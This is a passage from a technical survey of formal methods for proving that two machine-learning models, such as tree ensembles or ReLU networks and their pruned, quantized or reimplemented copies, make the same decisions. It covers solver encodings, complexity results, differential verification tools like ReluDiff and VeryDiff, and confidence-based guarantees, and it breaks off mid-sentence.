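*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) examines the leaf combinations directly. Its tool, VoTE, starts with the whole input domain as one box and follows a path through the first tree, shrinking the box at each split. It then takes the smaller box through the second tree, and so on. If the box becomes empty, the tool skips every combination that begins with that path. When it reaches a leaf in the last tree, it has a box of inputs and the ensemble's exact output for all of them.

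At each question, VoTE searches the smaller part of the box first, because that part is more likely to become empty soon. For random forests, this made the tool 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast as always searching the same side first.

VoTE checks whether a single model meets a requirement, such as keeping the same decision when an input changes slightly. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested it on ensembles that use six inputs to predict whether two vehicles will collide. Checking small boxes around the test inputs took 42 minutes for a random forest of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 20. After they retrained the forest on noisier data, its branches grew longer and the same check took nearly 15 hours. Boosted ensembles of the same size were faster to check.

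The same search could compare two ensembles by passing each box through the trees of both models and then comparing their decisions. That would double the number of trees, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

### Searching for a counterexample with a solver

A solver can look for a disagreement without listing all the combinations. Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024), in *Free Lunch in the Forest*, use this approach to remove trees from an ensemble without changing any decision. Their method, FIPE, alternates between two steps:

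1. Find new weights for the trees, with as many zeros as possible, that preserve the original decisions on a short list of inputs.
2. Search the whole input space for an input on which the original and reweighted ensembles disagree. If there is one, add it to the list and return to step 1. If there is none, the two ensembles are equivalent.

The search in step 2 is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its variables record which branch an input takes at each question, and its constraints keep the branches consistent across trees. For each pair of classes y and c, the solver searches the inputs that the original ensemble puts in class y and maximizes the new score for c minus the new score for y. If the maximum is positive, the input that attains it is a counterexample. If no pair of classes produces a counterexample, the solver has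 proved equivalence.

Finding the smallest ensemble is slow, so FIPE has a faster version that minimizes the sum of the weights instead. With it, Emine and colleagues reduced boosted ensembles of 1,000 trees to an average of 79 and proved that no decision had changed. This took 10 minutes on COMPAS and seven and a half hours on House-16H, a dataset with 16 numeric features. When they used three ordinary pruning methods to reach the same size, the best of them changed 14% of decisions on test cases.

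The two ensembles in each comparison contain the same trees with different weights, so the solver needs to track only one set of paths. To compare two separately trained ensembles, it would have to track paths through both sets of trees. The formulation allows this, but the experiments don't measure how long it would take.

*PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) found that some counterexamples are impossible inputs. One described a person who had never married but whose role in the household was "wife". Another described a person with both no prior offenses and more than three. FIPE has to preserve the original decision on such inputs, so it must keep more trees.

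PINE therefore searches only a region of plausible inputs. It fits a simple Bayesian network to the data and scores each input by how improbable it is. It then uses a second set of data to set the highest score allowed. With 99 inputs in this set and α = 0.05, the limit is the 95th lowest score. A new input from the same distribution falls inside the region with probability at least 1 − α. The solver proves that no decision changes within the region.

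On 12 datasets with ensembles of 30 trees of depth 2, PINE removed 45% of the trees at α = 0.05 and 68% at α = 0.8. The pruned and original ensembles made the same decisions on 99.96% and 99.15% of test inputs, respectively. At α = 0.8, however, the proof is only guaranteed to cover about 20% of future inputs, so most of that agreement is measured rather than proven.

Even at α = 0.05, PINE guarantees only that the disagreement rate is at most 5%. Agreement on about 60 sampled inputs in a row would support a similar bound, by the rule of three. Unlike sampling, the proof rules out every disagreement inside the region, however rare.

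The method takes much longer with deeper trees or more of them. At α = 0.8, the average time for 30 trees rose from 4 seconds at depth 2 to 16 minutes at depth 5. For trees of depth 3, it rose from 2 seconds with 10 trees to 13 minutes with 50. Yajima and Matsui warn that a timeout without a counterexample doesn't prove equivalence.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that better algorithms and hardware have made the best solvers for such problems between a thousand and a million times as fast as they were in the early 2000s. Exact comparison has therefore become practical for some ensembles.

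## Deciding equivalence of two neural networks exactly

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, as a decision tree does, but the network's regions can have sloped boundaries, and its outputs can vary within a region.

Each ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, the bias, to get z, and outputs max(0, z). The neuron is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. Inputs that produce the same pattern of active and inactive neurons form a flat-sided region, and on each region every output of the network is a linear function of the input, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. With n neurons there are up to 2^n patterns, though many of them are usually impossible.

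### Two one-neuron networks

Suppose two alarms read a sensor whose value x lies between 0 and 4. Each has one neuron and sounds if the neuron's output is at least 1:

reference: h = ReLU(x − 1)

new: h′ = ReLU(2x − 3)

The reference neuron becomes active at x = 1 and the new one at x = 1.5, so one of the four combined patterns is impossible:

| Reference neuron | New neuron | Inputs | Reference output | New output | Decisions |
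|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | both silent |
| active | inactive | 1 to 1.5 | x − 1 | 0 | both silent |
| active | active | 1.5 to 4 | x − 1 | 2x − 3 | both sound from x = 2 |
| inactive | active | none | | | |

The alarms are decision equivalent, although their outputs differ by as much as 2 (at x = 4, they are 3 and 5).

Suppose an engineer changes the new neuron's bias from −3 to −4. Its output then reaches 1 only at x = 2.5, so the alarms disagree whenever 2 ≤ x < 2.5. At x = 2.2, for example, the reference outputs 1.2 and sounds, while the new alarm outputs 0.4 and stays silent.

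### Giving both networks to a solver

Larger networks have too many regions to list, so researchers describe both networks to a solver in a single problem, known as a joint encoding. The two networks share one set of input variables, and each has its own variables for its neurons. A final constraint requires the two networks' top classes to differ. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, the input variables give a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the networks are decision equivalent on the stated domain.

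The only difficult part to encode is the ReLU. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) does this with a mixed-integer program, the kind of problem used earlier to compare tree ensembles. It needs a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0 on the neuron's total z, and a variable r that must be 0 or 1. The output h then has to satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u × r, h ≤ z − l × (1 − r).

If r = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z. If r = 0, the first and third force h to be 0. For the reference alarm, z = x − 1 lies between −1 and 3, so the last two constraints become h ≤ 3r and h ≤ x − r.

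A solver usually starts by letting r take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program it can solve quickly. It then fixes the r variables one after another until it finds a counterexample or rules one out. Tight bounds make this much faster. At x = 1, the reference neuron's true output is 0, but the relaxed problem allows values up to 0.75, or up to 5 with looser bounds of −10 and 10. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) lists three ways to compute the bounds: interval arithmetic, linear programs and mixed-integer programs. Interval arithmetic needs the least computation but generally gives the loosest bounds. If the bounds show that a neuron is always active or always inactive, it needs no r.

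Eleftheriadis and colleagues use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver instead, which combines logical search with arithmetic. It accepts the two cases of a ReLU directly:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

In each network, class i wins if its score is strictly higher than that of every class with a lower index and at least as high as that of every class with a higher index. With this condition encoded for both networks, the solver looks for an input on which their winning classes differ.

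Most SMT solvers can't handle exponentials, which rules out an exact encoding of activations such as the sigmoid. Softmax, which turns a network's final scores into probabilities, also uses exponentials. But it never changes which score is highest, so a test of decision equivalence can leave it out.

Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared networks with one hidden layer against networks with two, giving the solver ten minutes per pair. One task was to detect three consecutive ones in a string of ten bits, and the other was to classify handwritten digits of 784 pixels:

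| Task | Neurons in first network | Neurons in second network | Result for decision equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit strings | 10 | 5 + 5 | counterexample in 0.2 seconds |
| Bit strings | 35 | 15 + 15 | proved equivalent in 3 minutes |
| Bit strings | 150 | 40 + 40 | counterexample in 7.5 minutes |
| Bit strings | 200 | 50 + 50 | no answer |
| Digits | 10 | 10 + 10 | counterexample in 41 seconds |
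| Digits | 200 | 200 + 200 | counterexample in 2 minutes |

The solver proved only one of the 13 pairs equivalent, the 35-neuron pair. There are only 1,024 ten-bit strings, so if no other inputs matter, running both networks on all of them would be much faster than using the solver.

Finding a counterexample was far easier than proving that none exists. The solver reached an answer for digit networks with hundreds of neurons because they disagreed on at least one possible pixel grid. When Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared the 10-neuron digit network with a copy in which they had changed one of its 7,960 parameters, the solver couldn't decide in ten minutes whether the two always chose the same class. Yet it proved a network of 4,000 neurons equivalent to an identical copy in 26 minutes, probably because it could match the two sets of equations term by term. Network size is therefore a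 poor guide to how long a comparison will take.

### Following sets of inputs through both networks

In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) work through the regions directly. Their program starts with the whole input domain as one set and passes it through the reference network neuron by neuron. If a neuron is active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others, the program splits the set in two and continues with each part.

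The program describes each set as the points c + Gα, where c is a vector, G is a matrix and α is a list of numbers that satisfy linear constraints. Applying a layer's weights changes only c and G, and splitting a set adds a constraint on α. When a set reaches the end of the reference network, the program keeps the constraints, restores the original c and G, and passes this smaller set of inputs through the new network. At the end, both networks' outputs are linear functions of the same α.

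For the alarms, the first network splits the domain at x = 1. The new network then splits only the part above 1, at x = 1.5. This gives the three regions in the table without having to check the impossible fourth pattern.

To test decision equivalence on a final set, the program considers, for each class j, only the inputs for which the reference network scores j highest. For every other class, it then uses a linear program to maximize the new network's score for that class minus its score for j. If all these maxima are below zero, the networks agree on the whole set.

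The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The exact version took 15 hours in total on nine pairs of networks. A faster version starts with slightly enlarged sets that don't need splitting, and splits them only where the comparison fails. It took 26 minutes and is still sound.

Four of the nine pairs came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose networks have five inputs and 300 neurons each. Teuber and colleagues compared two of the original networks with retrained and smaller versions. They proved ε-equivalence with ε = 0.05 in 1.4 to 5.4 minutes, while an earlier mixed-integer method failed to finish three of the four proofs within three hours. They also proved decision equivalence for four pairs of classifiers for 64-pixel digits in 13 seconds to 12 minutes, but the mixed-integer method was faster on three of these pairs. The earlier published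 results for the mixed-integer method included a pair with 84 ReLU neurons in total, which allow up to 2 × 10^25 activation patterns.

All nine proofs cover only limited regions of the input space. Teuber and colleagues trained the networks so that they were likely to agree in these regions, and chose regions just large enough to be hard for the exact version of their program.

Another experiment tested how well the methods find counterexamples, using 900 small regions, each centered on an input where the two networks were known to disagree. Within two minutes, path enumeration found a counterexample in 890 of the regions and the mixed-integer method found one in 305. The mixed-integer solver first has to find values of r that are consistent across all the neurons, whereas path enumeration gets them from the sets it follows.

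### Why both problems are coNP-complete

All these methods can take exponential time. This is probably unavoidable in the worst case, because deciding ε-equivalence and deciding decision equivalence are both coNP-complete.

The first part shows that whenever two networks differ, there is short evidence of it. Using a counterexample as the evidence would require proving that its real-valued coordinates never need too many digits. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues instead used the activation pattern of both networks, which takes one bit per neuron. Both networks are linear on the inputs that produce a given pattern, so linear programs can quickly determine whether any of those inputs is a counterexample. The same change repairs a gap in the 2021 proof for ε-equivalence.

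Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, derives such results from a 1985 theorem of Sontag's. One can write a ReLU network's computation as a logical formula about adding real numbers, with a length proportional to the network's size. By Sontag's theorem, deciding whether some input satisfies such a formula is in NP.

The second part of the proof turns 3-SAT, the clause problem used earlier for tree ensembles, into a comparison of two networks. It represents "yes" by 1 and "no" by 0, and builds the logic from ReLUs:

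not q = 1 − q

q₁ or q₂ or q₃ = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

With n clauses, the clause values add up to n only if all the clauses hold. However, the inputs are real numbers, so the network also has to exclude values such as 0.5. After limiting each input x to the range from 0 to 1, it computes

t − x + ReLU(2x − 1),

which is positive only if x is within t of 0 or 1. If t is less than 1/(n + 3), these small deviations can't add up to a whole clause.

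An input therefore represents a solution exactly when it satisfies a list of strict inequalities. Let d be the largest amount by which an input exceeds any of the limits, so d is negative exactly when the input satisfies all of them. A network can compute d because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The reduction compares two networks with two classes. The first always scores class 1 two points higher than class 2. The second gives class 1 the score d and class 2 the score −d, so it chooses class 2 exactly when d is negative. The two networks are decision equivalent if and only if the clauses have no solution.

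The 2021 proof for ε-equivalence similarly adds a term to one network's outputs, and this term reaches ε only when the input satisfies every constraint. The proof couldn't be reused unchanged for decision equivalence, because a difference of exactly ε is enough to violate ε-equivalence, but a decision changes only if another class scores strictly higher.

### Ties can change the answer

When classes tie for the highest score, Wurm picks the one with the lowest index, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues do. The 2024 definition from Teuber and colleagues instead requires every class with the highest score in the reference network to also have the highest score in the new network, where other classes may tie with it.

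Suppose the reference network outputs (0.2, 0.8) and the new network outputs (0.5, 0.5). Under the lowest-index rule, the reference predicts class 2 and the new network predicts class 1, so the input is a counterexample. Under the 2024 definition it is not, because class 2 is one of the new network's top classes. If the two networks swap roles, the input is a counterexample under both rules.

Ties can also occur across whole regions. If every neuron in a network's last hidden layer is inactive, each score equals its bias, and some of the biases may be equal. A team should therefore check that its verifier breaks ties the same way as the deployed software. The hardness proof works under both rules, because its first network never ties and a tie in the second counts as agreement either way.

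### Comparing parameters

Another approach is to look for parameter changes that leave a network's function unchanged. Two such changes apply to every ReLU network: reordering the neurons in a layer along with their connections, and multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, ReLU(2x − 3) and 2 × ReLU(x − 1.5) are the same function.

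Deeper networks can compute the same function even when their neurons differ by more than order and scale, so a program cannot always decide equivalence by scaling every neuron in a standard way, matching up the neurons and comparing the numbers. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5) both equal ReLU(x − 1), but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. In each, the second neuron is inactive at the input where the first one switches on, so the output doesn't reveal the exact switching point. If a neuron is never active, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the function.

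*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) identifies all the parameter changes that leave a network's output unchanged for every input, for one family of networks, and gives a polynomial-time equivalence test. The two networks must have the same architecture, with two hidden layers and no more neurons in the first hidden layer than inputs. If both hidden layers have ten neurons, reordering and rescaling neurons are the only such changes for at least 99% of parameter settings.

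The test also requires the parameters to be generic, meaning they satisfy two conditions. First, the boundaries where neurons switch on or off must cross without coincidences. With two inputs, for example, no two boundaries may overlap along a line and no three may meet at a point. Second, the weight matrices and their products must have the highest possible rank, even after removing any set of neurons. Roughly, this rules out neurons whose effects duplicate or cancel one another.

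Arbitrarily small changes can make any network generic, but trained networks don't always satisfy the test's conditions. Pruning and quantization, two of the main reasons for comparing networks, can both produce networks that the test doesn't cover. Pruning sets many weights to exactly zero. If it leaves two first-layer neurons connected only to the same second-layer neuron, their outgoing weights are proportional and the rank condition usually fails. Quantization rounds weights, which can give two neurons identical incoming weights, so that their boundaries coincide.

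The test is difficult to extend to wider or deeper networks. If the first hidden layer has more neurons than there are inputs, the number of cases may grow exponentially. With more layers, comparing neighboring pairs of layers isn't enough, because some changes appear only when three or more layers act together.

The test also requires exactly equal outputs, which is stricter than decision equivalence. The two alarms would fail it even though they always make the same decision. Separately trained networks will almost never have identical outputs, so the test is more useful for recognizing a disguised copy of a network than for comparing a model with its replacement.

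### Real numbers and floating-point arithmetic

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, so they ignore the rounding differences described earlier. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives slightly more than 0.6, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two classifiers that group these additions differently and output "yes" for sums above 0.6 could therefore be equivalent in exact arithmetic and still disagree on a computer.

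*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that theoretically sound verifiers may be unsound for deployed networks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which uses solvers to check small parts of language models, limits its proofs to exact arithmetic and adds exhaustive tests of the actual software. Such tests require a small, finite domain. For larger domains, a team could require the winning class to lead by more than the largest possible rounding error.

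The solver can also make rounding errors. Teuber and colleagues found that a linear-programming solver sometimes returned very different maxima for the same problem, or reported that it had no solution. Wrongly discarding a region could hide a counterexample to equivalence, so their program uses exact fractions to confirm that a region is empty before discarding it.

Modeling the rounding exactly may be harder still. Wurm cites a proof that verifying a single network in arithmetic with a fixed number of digits is PSPACE-complete for some kinds of requirements. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than those in NP or coNP.

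*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard query language that lets users state which arithmetic they mean by declaring a number type, such as 32-bit floating point, for each network's inputs and outputs. It also describes a version of the language for real numbers.

The new format also lets users name several networks in one query. To test equivalence, a user declares both networks and asserts that their inputs are equal and their top classes differ. A declaration can also state that one network is equal to another or has the same structure. The previous version allowed only one network per query, so users had to merge the two models into one file first. As Roy and colleagues point out, the merged file was not the one that users deployed, and merging kept solvers from sharing bounds between copies of the same network.

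### Checking two implementations of the same model

The networks in these exact comparisons have at most a few thousand neurons, far fewer than a modern language model. For large models, researchers can answer the narrower question of whether two programs that run the same model with the same parameters compute the same function.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool for checking whether two implementations of a model are equivalent. It compares models in Hugging Face's Transformers library with their versions in the serving program vLLM. Each version's calculation forms a computation graph, whose nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication. The two graphs can look quite different because vLLM often combines several operations into one or stores a matrix with its rows and columns swapped.

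Emerge combines both graphs in one structure that groups nodes known to be equal. It first matches the inputs and parameters. If two nodes apply the same operation to equal inputs, their results must be equal, so it groups them too. For the remaining nodes, it runs both programs and looks for pairs with nearly the same values. It proposes a general rewrite rule that would explain each match, such as replacing a combined operation with two separate ones. If the rule passes a check, Emerge applies it throughout the graphs. Emerge treats the implementations as equivalent if their final outputs are in the same group.

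The tool matched both implementations of models from five families, taking from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to just under six minutes for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new ones. One of the new bugs caused some versions of GPT-2 to ignore a setting that controls how the model scales its attention scores.

These results are not a full proof. Of the 86 rules that Emerge used for the five models, an SMT solver proved 64, and the other 22 only passed randomized tests. Emerge also covers only the parts of a program that its test inputs activate. Two of the three bugs it missed were in branches that those inputs didn't reach.

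Emerge can handle billions of parameters because it never has to determine which neurons are active. It relies on the two programs having the same parameters and matching intermediate results. Separately trained models generally have neither, even if they always make the same decisions. Quantized copies have different parameters from the original, so showing that their outputs stay close requires bounds on how much the differences can grow from layer to layer.

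## Bounding the difference between two similar neural networks

A network and its rounded or pruned copy usually have the same layers and nearly the same weights. A verifier can use this similarity to bound how far apart their outputs can be, without working through every pattern of active neurons. If the bound is below ε throughout the domain, the networks are ε-equivalent.

The simplest way to get such a limit is to bound each network's output separately and subtract the two ranges. This works badly even for very simple functions, because it ignores the fact that both receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) compares 2.1x with 2x for x between −1 and 1. The first function ranges from −2.1 to 2.1 and the second from −2 to 2, so subtracting the ranges gives a difference of anything from −4.1 to 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which is always between −0.1 and 0.1.

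A verifier can avoid this by keeping x as a symbol, since 2.1x − 2x = 0.1x. This stops working once the functions pass through ReLUs, because max(0, 2.1x) is not linear for x between −1 and 1. If the verifier replaces each ReLU's output with its range, it gets a difference between −2 and 2.1, although the true difference lies between 0 and 0.1. In a deep network, later layers multiply such errors.

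Paulsen and colleagues tested existing verifiers by having them compare a network with itself. DeepPoly could not prove that the two copies had the same output, however long it ran, and ReluVal timed out after several hours. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved this in less than a second.

### Carrying the difference from layer to layer

ReluDiff uses an approach called differential verification. It pairs each neuron in the reference network with its counterpart in the new one and goes through both networks one layer at a time. For each pair, it keeps a range for each neuron's value and a third range for the difference between the two values. All differences start at zero because the networks receive the same input.

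Suppose a connection has weight w in the reference network and w′ in the new one, and the neurons that feed it output h and h′. The difference between the values that the connection passes on is

w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h.

The term w′(h′ − h) is the difference passed on from earlier layers, and (w′ − w)h is the difference due to the weight change in this layer. Summing both terms over all incoming connections and adding any change in the bias gives d = z′ − z, the difference between the two neurons' totals before the ReLU.

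The effect of the ReLU depends on whether each neuron is always active in the domain, always inactive, or unstable, meaning active for some inputs and inactive for others. The table gives the difference between the outputs, ReLU(z′) − ReLU(z), in all nine cases:

| | New neuron inactive | New neuron active | New neuron unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference neuron inactive** | 0 | z′ | ReLU(z′) |
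| **Reference neuron active** | −z | d | the larger of −z and d |
| **Reference neuron unstable** | −ReLU(z) | the smaller of z′ and d | between 0 and d |

In every case the result lies between 0 and d, so a ReLU never increases the size of a difference, though the next layer's weights still can.

The first layer of Paulsen and colleagues' example has two neurons. The new network rounds the weights to whole numbers:

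reference: h₁ = ReLU(1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂), h₂ = ReLU(1.1x₁ + x₂)

new: h₁′ = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), h₂′ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The input x₁ lies between 4 and 6, and x₂ between 1 and 5. For the first pair of neurons, d = 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, and for the second, d = −0.1x₁.

| Pair | Reference total | New total | Difference before ReLU | Difference after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2.9 to 9.3 | −2 to 10 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0 to 1.1 |
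| Second | 5.4 to 11.6 | 5 to 11 | −0.6 to −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.4 |

Suppose each network outputs its first neuron minus its second. The difference between the outputs then lies between 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 and 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7. These limits are exact, since the inputs (4, 5) and (6, 5) reach them. Bounding each network separately and subtracting gives a range of −14.9 to 16.6.

If rounding had also changed the first neuron's outgoing weight from 0.9 to 1, the formula would add 0.1 × h₁, which is at most 0.93, and the upper limit would rise to 2.63. A small weight change can therefore raise the limit a lot if the neuron's output is large.

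If the final range is too wide, ReluDiff checks some sample inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the domain and analyzes each part separately. It splits along the input that seems to have the most influence on the difference between the networks, which may not be the input with the most influence on either network's output.

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 842 queries about networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, classify handwritten digits, or recognize human activity from a phone's sensors. It proved 745 of them, while no other tool proved more than 413.

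### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

ReluDiff loses precision at unstable neurons, where it often replaces a formula with two constants. Paulsen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, use sloped bounds instead. In their example, the difference before one ReLU is d = 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, with both inputs between −2 and 2, so d lies between −0.4 and 0.4. ReluDiff uses these two constants as the limits after the ReLU. NeuroDiff uses

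0.5d − 0.2 ≤ difference after the ReLU ≤ 0.5d + 0.2.

For any given input, this range is half as wide. It also remains a formula in x₁ and x₂, so parts of it can cancel in later layers.

NeuroDiff can also introduce a new variable for the difference at an unstable pair. If this difference reaches the output by two routes, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, the shared variable lets the two contributions partly cancel. Each extra variable makes the matrices larger and the calculation slower, so NeuroDiff limits how many it adds and favors the early layers, where errors have the most layers left to grow through.

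The *NeuroDiff* paper applies each method to a small network with two hidden layers and a copy with rounded weights:

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, then subtraction | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloped bounds only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, sloped bounds and new variables | −1.65 to 1.18 |

VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues built for their work on δ-top-1 equivalence, represents the ranges as zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as

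c + g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + gₙεₙ,

where every εᵢ can be any number from −1 to 1 (these are variables, not the tolerance ε). The value therefore lies within |g₁| + … + |gₙ| of c, which takes only additions to work out. VeryDiff keeps one zonotope for each network and one for the difference. All three share variables, so the tool can tell when two uncertain values rise and fall together. In the NeuroDiff example above, it would write the difference after the ReLU as 0.5d + 0.2ε, with ε as a new variable.

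Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with several other tools on pruned networks, some of them retrained after pruning. One of the other tools, α,β-CROWN, is a leading general verifier that analyzes one network at a time, so it has to treat the pair as a single combined network. Marabou is another general verifier. The table shows how many ε-equivalence queries each tool settled:

| Tool | Aircraft: proved | Aircraft: counterexamples | Digits: proved | Digits: counterexamples |
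|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| Path enumeration (2021) | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

VeryDiff proved 24% more of the aircraft queries than α,β-CROWN and twice as many of the digit queries. On aircraft queries that both tools settled, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast. In a separate comparison, VeryDiff proved 169 aircraft queries and 457 digit queries, while NeuroDiff proved 121 and 410.

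The difference zonotope accounts for much of this. When Teuber and colleagues turned it off and subtracted the two networks' zonotopes instead, VeryDiff proved about one fifteenth as many digit queries.

VeryDiff found fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN on the digit networks (62 versus 110). Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN benefits from its adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that violate a requirement. VeryDiff tries only the center of each region and the points where its bounds suggest the largest violation. A team could therefore run an attack first, then use VeryDiff on the pairs for which the attack finds no counterexample. VeryDiff is sound but not guaranteed to be complete, so some queries may never get an answer.

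Researchers have since extended the method to other comparisons. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) adapts VeryDiff to compare a network with a copy whose activation functions are polynomials, so the copy can run on encrypted data. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses difference zonotopes to study how a network responds to changes in its input.

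All these methods depend on a sensible pairing of neurons. A tool that pairs neurons by position will find large weight differences between a network and a copy that only lists two neurons in a different order. Two separately trained networks have no natural pairing. Even with a good pairing, Teuber and colleagues warn that larger weight changes may reduce the method's advantage.

### Why a small difference does not prove the same decision

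Differential verification helps much less with decision equivalence. Suppose the reference network picks class k, and let g be its score for k minus its score for some other class j. All the verifier knows about g is that it is at least zero. Let m be the most by which this gap can shrink in the new network. Then

gap in the new network ≥ g − m ≥ −m.

If m is greater than zero, even if it is only 0.001, this does not rule out a negative gap, and therefore a different decision. Splitting the domain reduces m, but if the reference network's decision boundary runs through the domain, some of the parts will still contain inputs where g is zero.

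To prove decision equivalence, the verifier therefore has to rely mainly on its bounds for the individual networks. In Teuber and colleagues' experiments, calculating the difference zonotope as well only slowed the proofs down. They argue that the problem would affect any kind of difference bound, not just zonotopes.

Decision equivalence also rarely holds over a large domain, because pruning almost always changes some decisions. Earlier work therefore tested only small regions around individual inputs.

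### Requiring agreement only where the reference model is confident

The difference bound is useful when g is guaranteed to be at least some positive number t. If m is no larger than t, the gap in the new network can't become negative, so the decision stays the same. δ-top-1 equivalence provides such a t. It requires both networks to choose the same class on every input where the reference network gives some class a probability of at least δ, where δ is at least 0.5 and less than 1.

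The value of t follows from the softmax formula for the probability of class i, given the scores z₁, …, zₙ:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum, so pᵢ/pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). If pᵢ is at least δ, the other classes share at most 1 − δ, so pⱼ is at most 1 − δ. The ratio pᵢ/pⱼ is therefore at least δ/(1 − δ), and taking logarithms gives

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

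The required gap is the log-odds of δ, ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is 2.20 for δ = 0.9, 4.60 for δ = 0.99 and 16.1 for δ = 0.9999999. For example, if a verifier proves that no gap shrinks by more than 1.5, the networks are δ-top-1 equivalent for any δ of at least 0.82, because ln(0.82/0.18) is just over 1.5.

VeryDiff combines this condition with all its other constraints on the two networks. For each pair of classes k and j, it considers inputs where the reference network's score for k leads every other score by at least t. It uses a linear program to maximize the new network's score for j minus its score for k. If no pair gives a positive maximum, the networks are δ-top-1 equivalent on the domain.

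With two classes, the gap condition is the same as requiring a confidence of at least δ. With more classes, it also includes some less confident inputs. For ten classes and δ = 0.9, the top score might lead each of the other nine by exactly 2.20, which gives the top class a probability of only 0.5. The verifier has to prove agreement on these inputs too, so the method remains sound but can fail to prove equivalence for networks that are δ-top-1 equivalent. The problem shrinks as δ approaches 1. At δ = 0.99, the lowest probability included for ten classes is 0.92.

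Teuber and colleagues tested the method on networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. These networks have to work in real time, so physicists have a strong reason to prune them. Each domain was a box with sides measured in standard deviations of each input, rather than a small region around a single example. VeryDiff proved 77 queries, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. On the queries that both proved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast.

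α,β-CROWN obtained a guarantee for only ten of the networks, and for each of these VeryDiff proved one at least as strong. For three of the ten, the best either tool could do was δ = 0.9999999. Such a guarantee allows the new network to disagree whenever the reference network is anything less than 99.99999% confident.

### What the guarantee owes to the reference model's confidence

A network's confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right, but Teuber and colleagues argue that a team replacing a model already trusts the reference, including its confidence. They also note that the guarantee can be empty if the reference never reaches the threshold, and suggest training networks whose confidence matches their accuracy.

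Poor calibration does not make the proof wrong, because δ-top-1 equivalence only concerns whether the two models agree. If the reference is confidently wrong about an input, an equivalent model makes the same mistake. But calibration affects which inputs the proof covers. Doubling all the scores of a two-class network changes none of its decisions, but it raises a confidence of 0.90 to 0.99. The same δ can therefore cover very different shares of the inputs for two reference models that always make the same decisions.

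For this reason, δ means little unless a team also reports how often the reference model reaches it. The team can easily estimate this from unlabeled inputs, and the disagreement rate can't exceed the share of inputs on which the model falls short of δ. For the 9-billion-parameter version of Clef, a proof at δ = 0.7 would not have covered 16.3% of questions, including all of those on which the Q8_0 version flipped. Because the guarantee leaves out the inputs where flips are most likely, it best suits systems that send uncertain cases to a person or another model.

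### Certifying a share of the inputs

Another way to weaken the requirement is to allow large differences on a small share of inputs. In SimCert, Li and colleagues define ε-γ similarity, which holds if the outputs of two networks differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the domain. They measure the share by volume, which is equivalent to drawing inputs uniformly from the domain.

SimCert first uses differential verification to find two linear functions of the input, L(x) and U(x), that enclose the difference between the networks. If pruning has removed a neuron, SimCert puts a neuron that always outputs zero in its place, so that the layers still match. It then uses the inequality

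share within ε ≥ P(U ≤ ε) + P(L ≥ −ε) − 1.

To bound these two probabilities, an earlier method for single networks, PROVEN, relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which takes into account only how widely a quantity can range. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes into account its variance. For a quantity Z with variance σ² that is never more than M from its mean,

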